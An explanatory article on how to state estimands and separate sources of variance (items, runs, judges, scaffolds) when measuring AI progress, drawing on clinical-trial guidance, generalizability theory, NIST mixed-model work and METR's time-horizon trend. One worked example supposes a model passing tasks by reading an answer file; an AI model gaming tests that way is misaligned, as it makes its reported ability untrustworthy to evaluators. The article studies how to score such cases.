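# Estimands and sources of variance in measuring AI progress

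## Estimands, and where the spread in a score comes from

Researchers measure AI progress by giving AI systems tasks, scoring the results, and comparing the scores across systems and over time. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or jobs with a rule for scoring each one. Companies, governments and forecasters use the scores to judge which model is strongest and how quickly the field is moving. Two ideas from statistics help in deciding how far to trust these judgments. An estimand is the exact quantity researchers want to learn, defined before and separately from any method of estimating it. Sources of variance are factors that change a score when someone repeats the measurement, such as different questions, a different judge or another attempt.

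Suppose model B scores 74% on a benchmark, model A scores 71%, and someone concludes that "model B is better than model A, and progress is speeding up." The first half of the claim could mean that B is better at those particular questions or at the wider kind of work they represent. It also leaves open whether each model had one attempt or the best of five, whether both had the same tools, who marked the answers, and whether an answer counts if B got it by finding the answer key. The second half is even vaguer. Testing it requires a scale, because a gain from 90% to 95% is small in percentage points but halves the number of failures. It also requires a set of models (every release, or only the record-holders), a variable to track progress against (release date or computing power used), and an earlier period for comparison. Each way of filling these gaps produces a different claim, and a result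 that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Estimand, estimator, estimate

An estimator is the procedure that turns data into an estimate of the estimand, and the estimate is the resulting number. Suppose a software company wants to know what share of its programmers' requests model B would complete correctly in a single attempt. That share is the estimand. The company draws 200 requests at random, runs B once on each, and computes the fraction that pass. This procedure is the estimator, and its result, say 74%, is the estimate. Another analyst might weight the requests differently to correct for an unlucky sample and still be estimating the same share. But changing "a single attempt" to "the best of five attempts" changes the estimand, even though the requests and most of the code stay the same.

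Drug regulators turned this distinction into a working rule in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1). ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. Bretz, in slides from the guideline's consultation period, illustrates the need for it with dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug. The company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had talked imprecisely, and nobody had recognised that some of the "missing data" were not missing. ICH endorsed the topic in 2014, released a draft in August 2017 and adopted the final text in November 2019. The FDA issued the American guidance, *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021), in May 2021.

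ICH asks trial planners to start with the trial's objective, turn it into an estimand, choose an estimator that fits the estimand, and then check how far the estimate depends on the estimator's assumptions. Planners should not choose the question based on which data are easy to collect. To describe an estimand fully, they state which treatments they are comparing, in which patients, on what outcome, and with what summary (a difference in average blood sugar, for instance). They must also state how they will handle events that disturb the measurement.

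### Events that change what a result means

Those disturbances are called intercurrent events. In a trial, an intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and affects what later measurements mean or whether they exist. For example, a patient might stop taking the drug, start another one, or die. In AI evaluation, the term covers anything that happens during a measurement and changes what the result means, such as a model cheating on a task.

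The difficulty arose in PIONEER-1, a diabetes trial that compared the effects of semaglutide and a placebo on blood sugar. Doctors could prescribe rescue medication to patients whose blood sugar stayed too high. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.7% of the placebo group took additional glucose-lowering therapy, compared with 4.0% of those on the highest semaglutide dose. The extra drugs lower blood sugar in the placebo group and so hide part of semaglutide's effect, which may or may not be a flaw, depending on the question the trial is meant to answer.

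ICH describes five strategies. Under a treatment-policy strategy, the analyst uses every patient's final blood sugar, whether or not the patient took rescue medication. This estimates the effect of starting semaglutide when doctors give rescue medication if it fails. Under a hypothetical strategy, the analyst estimates what the readings would have been if nobody had taken rescue medication. This isolates the effect of semaglutide, but it depends on outcomes that nobody observed for the patients who took rescue medication.

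A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so that needing rescue medication, for instance, counts as treatment failure. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example from a trial for nasal polyps. Some patients had surgery, which is a bad outcome but improves nasal scores afterwards. Using those later scores unadjusted would have credited the treatment with the effect of surgery, so the investigators counted surgery as a bad outcome in the endpoint.

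Under a while-on-treatment strategy, the analyst uses only readings taken up to the event. The principal-stratum strategy restricts the question to a particular kind of patient, such as those who would not need rescue medication whichever treatment they got. Since each patient gets only one treatment, the analyst cannot directly observe who those patients are. ICH warns against comparing the patients in each treatment group who took no rescue medication, because semaglutide changes which patients those are.

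The choice of strategy also determines which data count as missing. If a patient's readings stop after rescue medication, the later readings are missing under a treatment-policy strategy, which would include them, but not under a hypothetical strategy, which would exclude them anyway.

The choice of estimand can change a trial's result considerably. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) cites a trial comparing weekly with daily insulin. The estimated difference in glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar) was −0.18 percentage points under the hypothetical estimand, which assumes everyone follows the regimen and takes no other treatment, and −0.09 under treatment policy. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the trial settles little about insulin, but two defensible estimands gave estimates that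 differed by a factor of two. Cro and colleagues also reviewed 255 randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2020. None stated its estimand in full, and a statistician could reconstruct it from the methods in only 117 (46%). Most of the investigators must have planned their trials before the guideline existed, so these results reflect the practice that regulators wanted to change.

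Researchers who name their estimands can still disagree about which one matters most. Troxel and colleagues argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2026 that journals should print only treatment-policy results in the main text and move the rest to supplements, partly because hypothetical effects rest on assumptions that no data can check. In their 2026 reply, Keene and colleagues agreed that the choice of estimand changes the result, but argued that treatment-policy estimates also need uncheckable assumptions once patients drop out, and that patients and prescribers often want to know what the drug itself does.

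The same choices arise in AI testing. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but passed 10 of those by reading a file with the answers. Counting every pass gives 60%. Counting the 10 as failures, as a composite strategy would, gives 50%. Dropping those tasks gives 50 out of 90, or 56%, which is the shortcut that ICH warns against. Without access to the file, the model would have scored between 50% and 60%, and measuring the exact rate would require a new run.

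### Items, runs, raters, scaffolds

Most of what changes a score is more ordinary than cheating, which is a discrete event that an evaluator can look for. An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one attempt by one AI system at one item. Repeated runs can differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A rater is the human or AI that scores an answer, and a judge is an AI rater. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, rules for retrying) that lets it attempt tasks.

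A facet is any condition of a measurement that could have been different, such as the items, runs, raters, prompts or scaffolds. A facet is fixed if the claim covers only the conditions the study used, and random if those conditions stand for a wider population. If B's developer claims 74% on these 200 questions, items are a fixed facet. If the claim is about programming questions in general, items are random, and the choice of these 200 becomes a source of error. The American standards institute NIST estimates accuracy separately for the two cases, calling the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

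Whether a facet is fixed or random depends on the claim, not on the data, and analysts disagree about it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random, because the aim is a result that holds over all the items and wordings someone might have drawn. He treats the judge model as fixed, because people usually choose a judge on purpose and do not want to generalise to a population of judges. He also treats temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, as fixed, because it is more like a chosen level than a random draw. He counts a harness as another variant of the prompt. Someone else could reasonably object that readers take "B scored 74%" as a fact about B that should hold under a different judge, which would make the judge a random facet.

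### Generalizability theory

The tools for working with facets come from educational testing, where the usual worry is whether a pupil's essay mark reflects the pupil or the examiner. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is the other standard reference. Classical test theory, an older approach, splits a score into a true part and a single error term. With generalizability theory, the analyst estimates separately how much of the error comes from raters, test items or the occasion of testing, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains in a study of human and AI essay marking.

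Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. It can be split into variance components, each of which is the part that comes from one facet, such as the judge or the item, or from an interaction of facets. An interaction is a joint effect that neither facet produces alone. For example, a judge who is harsher than another on every kind of item adds a judge effect, whereas a judge who is harsh on poems and lenient on code adds an interaction between item and judge.

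Suppose one model answers N items, each of M judges scores every item, and the whole thing happens R times. A single score is then the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a judge effect, an item-by-judge effect and a residual for everything else, including luck. If these effects are independent, their variances add, and averaging n independent draws divides a variance by n. The variance of the model's mean score is therefore

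V(mean score) = V(item)/N + V(judge)/M + V(item × judge)/(NM) + V(residual)/(NMR)

Each component shrinks only with the number of separate draws the study takes of it. A judge's general harshness shifts all N scores by the same amount, so adding items does not average it out, and V(judge) is not divided by N. The residual shrinks fastest, but dividing it by M assumes that each judge scores a fresh attempt or that the luck lies in the judging. If three judges all read the same lucky answer, they share the luck, and it behaves like part of the item.

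The standard error is the square root of this variance. It is the typical distance by which the mean score would miss the estimand if someone repeated the measurement many times with fresh draws of every random facet. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the estimand in 95% of such repetitions. Here, the range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

### More items or more judges

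Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the variance components are 0.04 for items, 0.0025 for judges, 0.05 for the item-by-judge interaction and 0.1 for the residual, with one run each (R = 1). The judge component is the smallest, but its square root is 0.05, so a judge's overall severity typically differs from the average by about five points on a hundred-point scale.

| Design | Item term | Judge term | Item × judge term | Residual term | Standard error |
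|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 judge | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 items, 1 judge | 0.000004 | 0.0025 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.050 |
| 100 items, 3 judges | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.042 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 items lowers the standard error from 0.066 to 0.050. More items cannot bring it below 0.05, because that much error comes from the judge. Adding two more judges on the original 100 items lowers it to 0.042 and takes 300 judgments instead of 10,000.

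The usual error bars don't show this. An analyst with scores from one judge sees only the spread across items, which has a variance of 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.19. She divides by the number of items, takes the square root, and reports a standard error of 0.044 for 100 items and 0.0044 for 10,000. The correct values, with the judge as a random facet, are 0.066 and 0.050. If the errors are normally distributed, her "95%" interval contains the estimand about 80% of the time in the small study and about 14% of the time in the large one. In Messing's simulations, the coverage of naive intervals also falls as the number of items grows.

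Her standard error of 0.0044 is still correct for a narrower estimand, the average score that this particular judge would give over all such items, because the judge is then fixed and the judge term drops out. Her mistake is using it as the error bar for a claim about the model's quality.

A comparison of two models, like the one between A and B at the start, is somewhat kinder. When one judge scores both, its general severity lowers both scores equally and cancels in the difference, and the same goes for items that are hard for everyone. What survives is the interaction between model and judge, as when a judge gives higher marks to B's longer answers while another judge does not. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a preprint on benchmarks with AI judges, writes the error of such comparisons as

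V(model × item)/N + V(model × judge)/M + V(model × item × judge)/(NM) + V(residual)/(NMR)

Anand points out that adding items does not reduce the model-by-judge variance. This limits the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance between models divided by that variance plus the error variance. The coefficient runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1. With a single judge and unlimited items, it can be no higher than V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × judge)). If real differences between models have three times the variance of the model-by-judge interaction, the limit is 0.75. Anand notes that the algebra is standard, but how large the interaction is in practice remains an open question. In his data, it is large when judges grade answers one at a time against a rubric and close to zero when they pick the better of two answers.

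Without repeated runs, a model attempts each item once and each judge scores it once, so we can't distinguish a real three-way interaction between model, item and judge from chance. Anand therefore had every judge score each answer three times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the same point about a single graded answer, which could reflect either an unusual strength on that item or a lucky guess.

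### Design studies

A design study, or D-study, uses the formula with estimated variance components to predict the error of a measurement plan before anyone runs it. The analyst first runs a small pilot in which several judges score the same items under several prompts, then fits a statistical model to estimate the components, and then enters different values of N, M and R into the formula.

With the components above and a budget of 1,000 judgments, one judge on 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.052. Having one judge score 100 items ten times each is worse, at 0.059, because repetition reduces only the residual. Eight judges on 125 items give 0.028. These figures depend on the components. If both judge components are zero, one judge on 1,000 items does better than eight judges on 125, with a standard error of 0.012 rather than 0.020. The Stanford chapter therefore recommends adding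 raters where raters disagree, and adding items where models do well on some items and badly on others.

Messing ran a design study on AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers cross safety lines, and found that the judge panel accounted for 43.8% of the variance. He projected error and cost for 360 possible designs. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each, on the same 141 items, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. He cautions that these recommendations depend on which prompts and judges were in the pilot. A pilot with three near-identical judges would show little disagreement, so the resulting plan would look more precise than it is.

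This analysis does not detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives extra marks for length, the judges agree, so the judge components come out small, and adding judges does not remove the bias. The Stanford chapter compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable, meaning consistent, but not accurate.

### Three views of how to measure progress

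Researchers disagree about which of these problems to tackle first. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, apply the clinical-trial framework to AI and would start by specifying the estimand. An evaluator would fix the metric, the population of tasks, the data collection method and the summary measure before choosing an estimator. On this view, readers can't interpret an error bar unless they know what quantity is being estimated.

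Others would follow one trend line. They put many models on a single scale, such as the time horizon (the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a system completes with a stated probability) or the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's single score per model, estimated from many benchmarks). They argue that errors that could swap the ranks of two neighbouring models matter much less when estimating the slope across years of releases.

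The remaining view puts construct validity ahead of both. Construct validity is whether a quantity, even if measured perfectly, captures the ability it is said to capture. Defenders of this view see little use in a precise estimand or a smooth trend for a score that nobody has shown to measure that ability.

The disagreement has practical consequences. The three camps differ on whether results from a handful of runs on particular tasks support a claim about other tasks, and on whether a new judge, scaffold or scoring rule adds noise to a score or changes what the score measures. They also differ on whether the available data are enough to estimate a rate of progress, let alone a change in that rate, and on what outcome would count as showing that a forecast was wrong.

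## The case for naming the estimand before reporting a score

Proponents argue that a benchmark score with no stated estimand can't settle even a basic question such as which of two models is better. Binette and Reiter, who proposed adapting the clinical-trial framework to AI, complain that evaluators too often stop after computing a benchmark score. Without an estimand, they write, "we are simply computing metrics for which there is no context for uncertainty."

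### Which model follows instructions better?

Binette and Reiter's example for language models uses the Format-Following benchmark, whose 494 items ask a model to lay out its answer in a given format. They sorted the items into three equal groups by how well a set of language models did on them. They then dropped the hardest group, where open models scored very low, and compared two small open models on the rest.

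| Group of questions | Llama 2 7b | Mistral 7b |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 80% |
| Hard | 36% | 45% |

If a share w of the questions is easy, Llama's expected success rate is 36 + 52w percent and Mistral's is 45 + 35w percent. The two are equal when w is 9/17, or about 53%. A company whose requests are 70% easy should prefer Llama (72.4% against 69.5%), and one whose requests are 30% easy should prefer Mistral (55.5% against 51.6%). Which model is better at following formats therefore depends on the mix of questions, and if nobody specifies a mix, the comparison uses the one chosen by whoever assembled the benchmark.

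Each group has only about 165 questions, so these data don't firmly establish that Llama is better on easy questions and Mistral on hard ones. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval for Llama's lead on easy questions runs from about 0 to 16 points, and the interval for Mistral's lead on hard questions includes zero. The example's arithmetic still holds for any two models whose strengths differ in this way.

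### The parts of an estimand

In the framework, an evaluator starts with the purpose of the evaluation and the system under test, then states four things. The population is the set of cases the result should cover, such as all formatting requests from a company's customers. The data acquisition strategy is how she obtains cases and labels and handles missing labels or disagreement among annotators. The metric is what she measures on each case, here pass or fail, and the aggregation is how she combines those measurements, here an unweighted average. She chooses an estimator and a way to estimate its uncertainty only after stating these. Binette and Reiter want evaluators to report all this prominently rather than in footnotes and caveats.

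Binette and Reiter count data acquisition as part of the target, and Binette's earlier work on a system that groups patents by inventor shows why. Annotators made the "true" groupings by correcting the system's output, which biased them towards leaving it alone. The team therefore measured how far the output was from a version with the obvious errors fixed, rather than from the truth. Binette and Reiter say the distance to this corrected version should have been the stated estimand, because it is clear and still useful to anyone trying to improve the system.

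Stating the population can also show that an estimator doesn't fit it. In another of their examples, two models group 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. The F-score combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of real matches found. Model A scores 0.87 on the full set and model B scores 0.73. But when the evaluator labels the photographs of only ten randomly chosen people, B averages 0.90 and wins 66% of the time. The population here is pairs of photographs. The full set has about 2.3 matching pairs for every 100 non-matching ones, while a ten-person sample has 10. The small sample has too few opportunities for false matches, so it overstates the score of a model that makes many of them. Once the evaluator sees this, she can use an estimator that treats people, not pairs, as the units she sampled.

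An estimator can also be right on average and still usually favour the wrong model. Binette and Reiter trained two simple methods on random samples of 2,000 districts to predict house prices in California. The typical error was about $200,000 for linear regression and $74,000 for a decision tree. Cross-validation, which tests a method on data held out from training, estimated both errors with almost no bias but favoured the worse method in 75% of simulated samples. The linear method predicted prices of minus several million dollars for a few unusual districts, which most samples missed.

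For language models, they propose defining the population explicitly, for instance with a set of prompt templates or a program that generates prompts. If no single population suits every user, evaluators can report scores for several narrow ones, such as each format or difficulty level, and state how they weight those scores in any overall ranking.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to public leaderboards of AI agents, which are models with tools and software that let them act over many steps. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 software repositories. The leaderboard counts every problem equally, so the repositories with the most problems have the most influence on the score. When Huang weighted each repository equally instead, Claude 4.5 Opus in the Live-SWE-agent scaffold fell from 79.2% to 76.8%,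 while Doubao-Seed-Code in the TRAE scaffold fell from 78.8% to 78.0%, which reversed their order. Neither weighting is wrong, but the first measures the share of all problems solved and the second measures the average success rate across repositories.

However, the confidence intervals for those two scores overlap almost completely. Among the 45 pairs of the top ten entries, Huang found 5 with a clear winner under equal weighting, 1 where changing the weights made a difference beyond the noise, and 39 where the data could not establish a lead of at least two points. After he corrected for making 45 comparisons, no pair had an interval that excluded zero. Reweighting moved the estimated gap by at least two points in 31 pairs, so the choice of population matters, but sampling error more often prevented him from naming a winner. On another leaderboard, Open Agent, equal weighting did not change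 the leader and moved no score by more than 2.7 points.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

That sampling error also depends on the estimand, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues explain in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report for the American standards institute. An evaluator can use the same average to estimate both benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own questions) and generalized accuracy (on all questions of the same kind), but the error is smaller for benchmark accuracy.

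The distinction is familiar in other fields. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) illustrates it with an experiment on 96 lawyers. The same estimator is unbiased for the effect among those 96 and, if they are a random sample of California lawyers, for the effect among all lawyers in the state. However, its sampling variance differs between the two cases.

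Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model solves half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. Its benchmark accuracy is 0.7. The success probabilities lie 0.2 above or below that average, so the variance between items is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within an item, which is the luck of a single run, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easier items and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the harder ones, or 0.17 on average. With N items and R independent runs of each, the standard errors are

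SE(benchmark) = √(0.17/(NR))

SE(generalized) = √(0.04/N + 0.17/(NR))

| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.020 |

With unlimited runs, the evaluator would know exactly how well the model does on these 100 items. But she would still have only 100 items from which to judge the rest, so no number of repetitions can bring the generalized error below 0.020. Psychologists are familiar with this problem. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticised a study that emailed more than 250,000 people under names associated with Black or White Americans. The study used only ten names, and the large number of recipients did not make up for having so few.

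The table also shows the problem with a common shortcut, which is to divide the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. With one run per item, the scores are zeros and ones with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the sum of the two components, 0.04 and 0.17. The shortcut therefore gives a standard error of 0.046, which is correct for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The evaluator needs at least two runs per item to separate the components. She can then estimate the within-item variance from the differences between runs on the same item, without fitting a statistical model. Keller and colleagues call such methods regression-free.

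### Significant on one estimand and not on the other

Suppose a second model, B, solves 50 of the items with probability 0.9 and the other 50 with probability 0.6. Its benchmark accuracy is 0.75, five points above that of the first model, A. Each model gets ten runs per item. B's within-item variance averages 0.165, so the standard error of the gap in benchmark accuracy is √((0.17 + 0.165)/1000) = 0.018. If the measured gap equals the true one, the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points, and B is significantly better on these items.

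The result for generalized accuracy also depends on which items B finds easy. If A finds the same 50 items easy, B equals A on those and beats it by 0.1 on every other item. The gap hardly varies from item to item, so the standard error rises only to 0.019 and B is still significantly better.

But suppose only 25 of B's easy items are also easy for A. B's lead is then 0 on 25 items, 0.4 on 25, 0.1 on 25 and −0.3 on the last 25. It still averages 0.05, but its variance across items is 0.0625, which raises the standard error to 0.031. The interval now runs from −1.1 to 11.1 points. B is better on these 100 items, but another 100 might include more on which A does better. Testing both models on 400 such items with ten runs each would lower the standard error to 0.015. Unlimited runs on the original 100 would lower it only to 0.025.

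Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models through their developers' APIs on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The shortcut formula gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than the regression-free method. The shortcut was valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs made the intervals narrower. All the methods gave similar estimated scores. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as A and B do above.

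### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, which describes how success depends on both the AI system and the question. In a simple version, the probability p that system m solves item i satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(m) + b(i), with b(i) drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The system's ability, a(m), is a fixed effect, and the item's easiness, b(i), is a random effect. The evaluator fits the model to all the results at once, then averages p over the distribution of b(i) to get generalized accuracy. This average differs from the success rate on an item of average difficulty. With a(m) = 1 and σ = 2, a system solves such an item 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%.

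Evaluators still have to decide which effects are random. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) reports a comparison in which language models answered yes-or-no questions about each of 200 research papers. The analysts treated the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so their conclusions could apply to other papers but only for the same questions. They found no significant difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and four other models.

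A mixed model can use data more efficiently because results from one part of an evaluation inform estimates for another. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) build this into *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute that groups runs within items, items within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains. A low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another, especially when the second has little data. They recommend the approach especially for expensive agent tests that yield fewer than 20 results. Among the methods NIST compares, a mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

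The fitted model also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. This complicates the remedy of defining a population by difficulty, because an evaluator has to say for whom the questions are difficult. Binette and Reiter used difficulty for language models, and labels from human experts could have produced different groups.

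Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate variance between questions from variance within them. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but that their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. The two findings are linked, because when a system passes 83% of the time, its two variances, measured on the probability scale, must add up to 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, so if one is larger the other is smaller. An evaluator estimating generalized accuracy would gain more from repeated runs on Formal Fallacies than on Penguins in a Table, where writing new questions would help more than rerunning the existing ones.

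### Is the wider population real?

All the figures for generalized accuracy depend on the assumption that the items are like a random sample from some population, and hardly any benchmark's items are. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, made this objection to research on crime and punishment. They imagine a researcher who surveys the women in one shelter for victims of domestic abuse. She can treat the current residents as the whole population, but then she learns nothing about other shelters. Or she can assume that they are a random sample from all the residents that the same social processes might have produced. Berk and Freedman argue that this population is defined circularly, as whatever the sample would be a random sample of, and conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

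They also show that the error can be large even when a real population exists. In one simulation, a probation officer who has just cited someone for a violation is more likely to cite the next person. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058. Benchmark questions that come in families can depend on one another in a similar way, and the usual formula then also understates the standard error.

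Ernest Davis, whom Binette and Reiter quote in support of naming the estimand, would like every result to be a claim about problems with stated characteristics. But he acknowledges that representative or random samples of such problems are rare outside automatically generated benchmarks.

One response is to claim only accuracy on the benchmark itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes this as natural in AI evaluation, because evaluators often build the test set in advance and treat it as the population of interest. Such a claim is easy to defend, but it covers only the questions in the test set. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that people use benchmarks to learn about similar but not identical tasks, and argues that a score is rarely a good estimate of performance on them.

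The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey give a better response in a passage reproduced in *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024). They compare inference to a bridge that crosses a river via an island. A geneticist can use statistics to reach the island, generalising from her fruit flies to the particular race she studied. She then needs knowledge of biology to generalise to all fruit flies, and Cornfield and Tukey think she will often be wise to do so. Textbooks disagree about where the statistical part ends. Sterba (2009) contrasts psychology texts that deny any formal basis for generalising from non-random samples with others, including one by Lee Cronbach, that allow it under certain conditions.

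On this account, the standard error for generalized accuracy measures uncertainty about accuracy on questions produced the same way as the benchmark's. It doesn't account for differences between those questions and real work, so anyone making a claim about real work needs a separate argument and should usually allow for more uncertainty than the error bar shows. The objection therefore counts strongly against vague populations but less against the proposal to name them. A company that samples 200 requests at random from last month's logs has a real population, though it still has to argue that next month will be similar.

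### Does the model assume too much?

Mixed models bring further assumptions. The simple version above assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, which is false in the worked example, where items have only two levels of difficulty. It also assumes that an item that is easy for one system is easy for the others. When different items are easy for A and B, an evaluator who fits that version treats these differences as luck, and her interval for the gap is too narrow. She can add a term for each pairing of system and item, but she has to know to do so. Luettgau and colleagues add that users of their Bayesian version must choose prior distributions, which express what they believed before seeing the data, and run several checks on the fit.

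Proponents reply that simpler methods have assumptions too, and that evaluators can at least test some of those behind a mixed model. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) reports one such test. It fitted mixed models to the verdicts of AI judges, froze the models, and collected 100 new batches of verdicts. It then checked how often a judge's verdicts changed between items at different distances apart in a batch. The models' 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed rates, close to the expected 34.2. The paper calls this a diagnostic, not a formal test of fit, and the models describe judges' verdicts, not the difficulty of benchmark questions.

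Keller and colleagues claim the gain in precision only for well-specified models, whose assumptions roughly match the data. An evaluator who doubts the match can compute the regression-free estimate from the same runs. If the two estimates of generalized accuracy differ noticeably, the regression-free one is safer because it doesn't depend on the shape of the difficulty distribution. If they agree, the model's narrower interval could still be wrong, since a model that omits differences in which items suit which system can estimate the average correctly but get the error bar wrong.

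## The case for following one trend line

Even if most comparisons between neighbouring models are inconclusive, the improvement over several years is much larger than the error on any one model. The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and plots each model's time horizon against its release date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes (95% interval 1.6 to 6.9), and that of Claude Opus 4.5, first measured in December 2025, at 320 minutes (170 to 729). The second horizon is about 91 times as long as the first, a gain of 6.5 doublings. Even with GPT-4 at the top of its interval and Opus 4.5 at the bottom, the ratio would be about 25. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and a cut of that size would lower the ratio from 91 to 73.

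Progress is much less clear over a few months. GPT-5's interval, 117 to 480 minutes, overlaps most of Opus 4.5's. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a METR note (2026) by one of the original paper's main authors, says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It considers the long-run slope far more important than any single model's horizon. Whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly affects that slope.

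If every human time in METR's suite were 30% too long, every horizon would also be 30% too long, and the ratios between them would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, but the effect is limited because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and twice too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true span would be 12.3 doublings and the measured growth about 8% too high. The METR author makes a similar argument, but also passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. A systematic error confined to those tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

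In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were less stable, changing by a factor of 2.3 under a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

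### Why a single scale is useful

An ordinary benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show progress over several years, because early models all score near zero on a hard one and recent models all score near 100% on an easy one. Comparing models from 2023 and 2026 therefore requires a scale that extends beyond any one test.

Decision-makers also need a number they can act on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the finding that scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR could hardly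 have stated such a result from a table of separate benchmark scores. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR cautioned that it might exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR groups similar tasks into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

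Next, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The METR author estimates that using ordinary averages would lengthen the human times by about 25%.

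METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But someone who gives up after six hours has still shown that the task can take longer than that, and when ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

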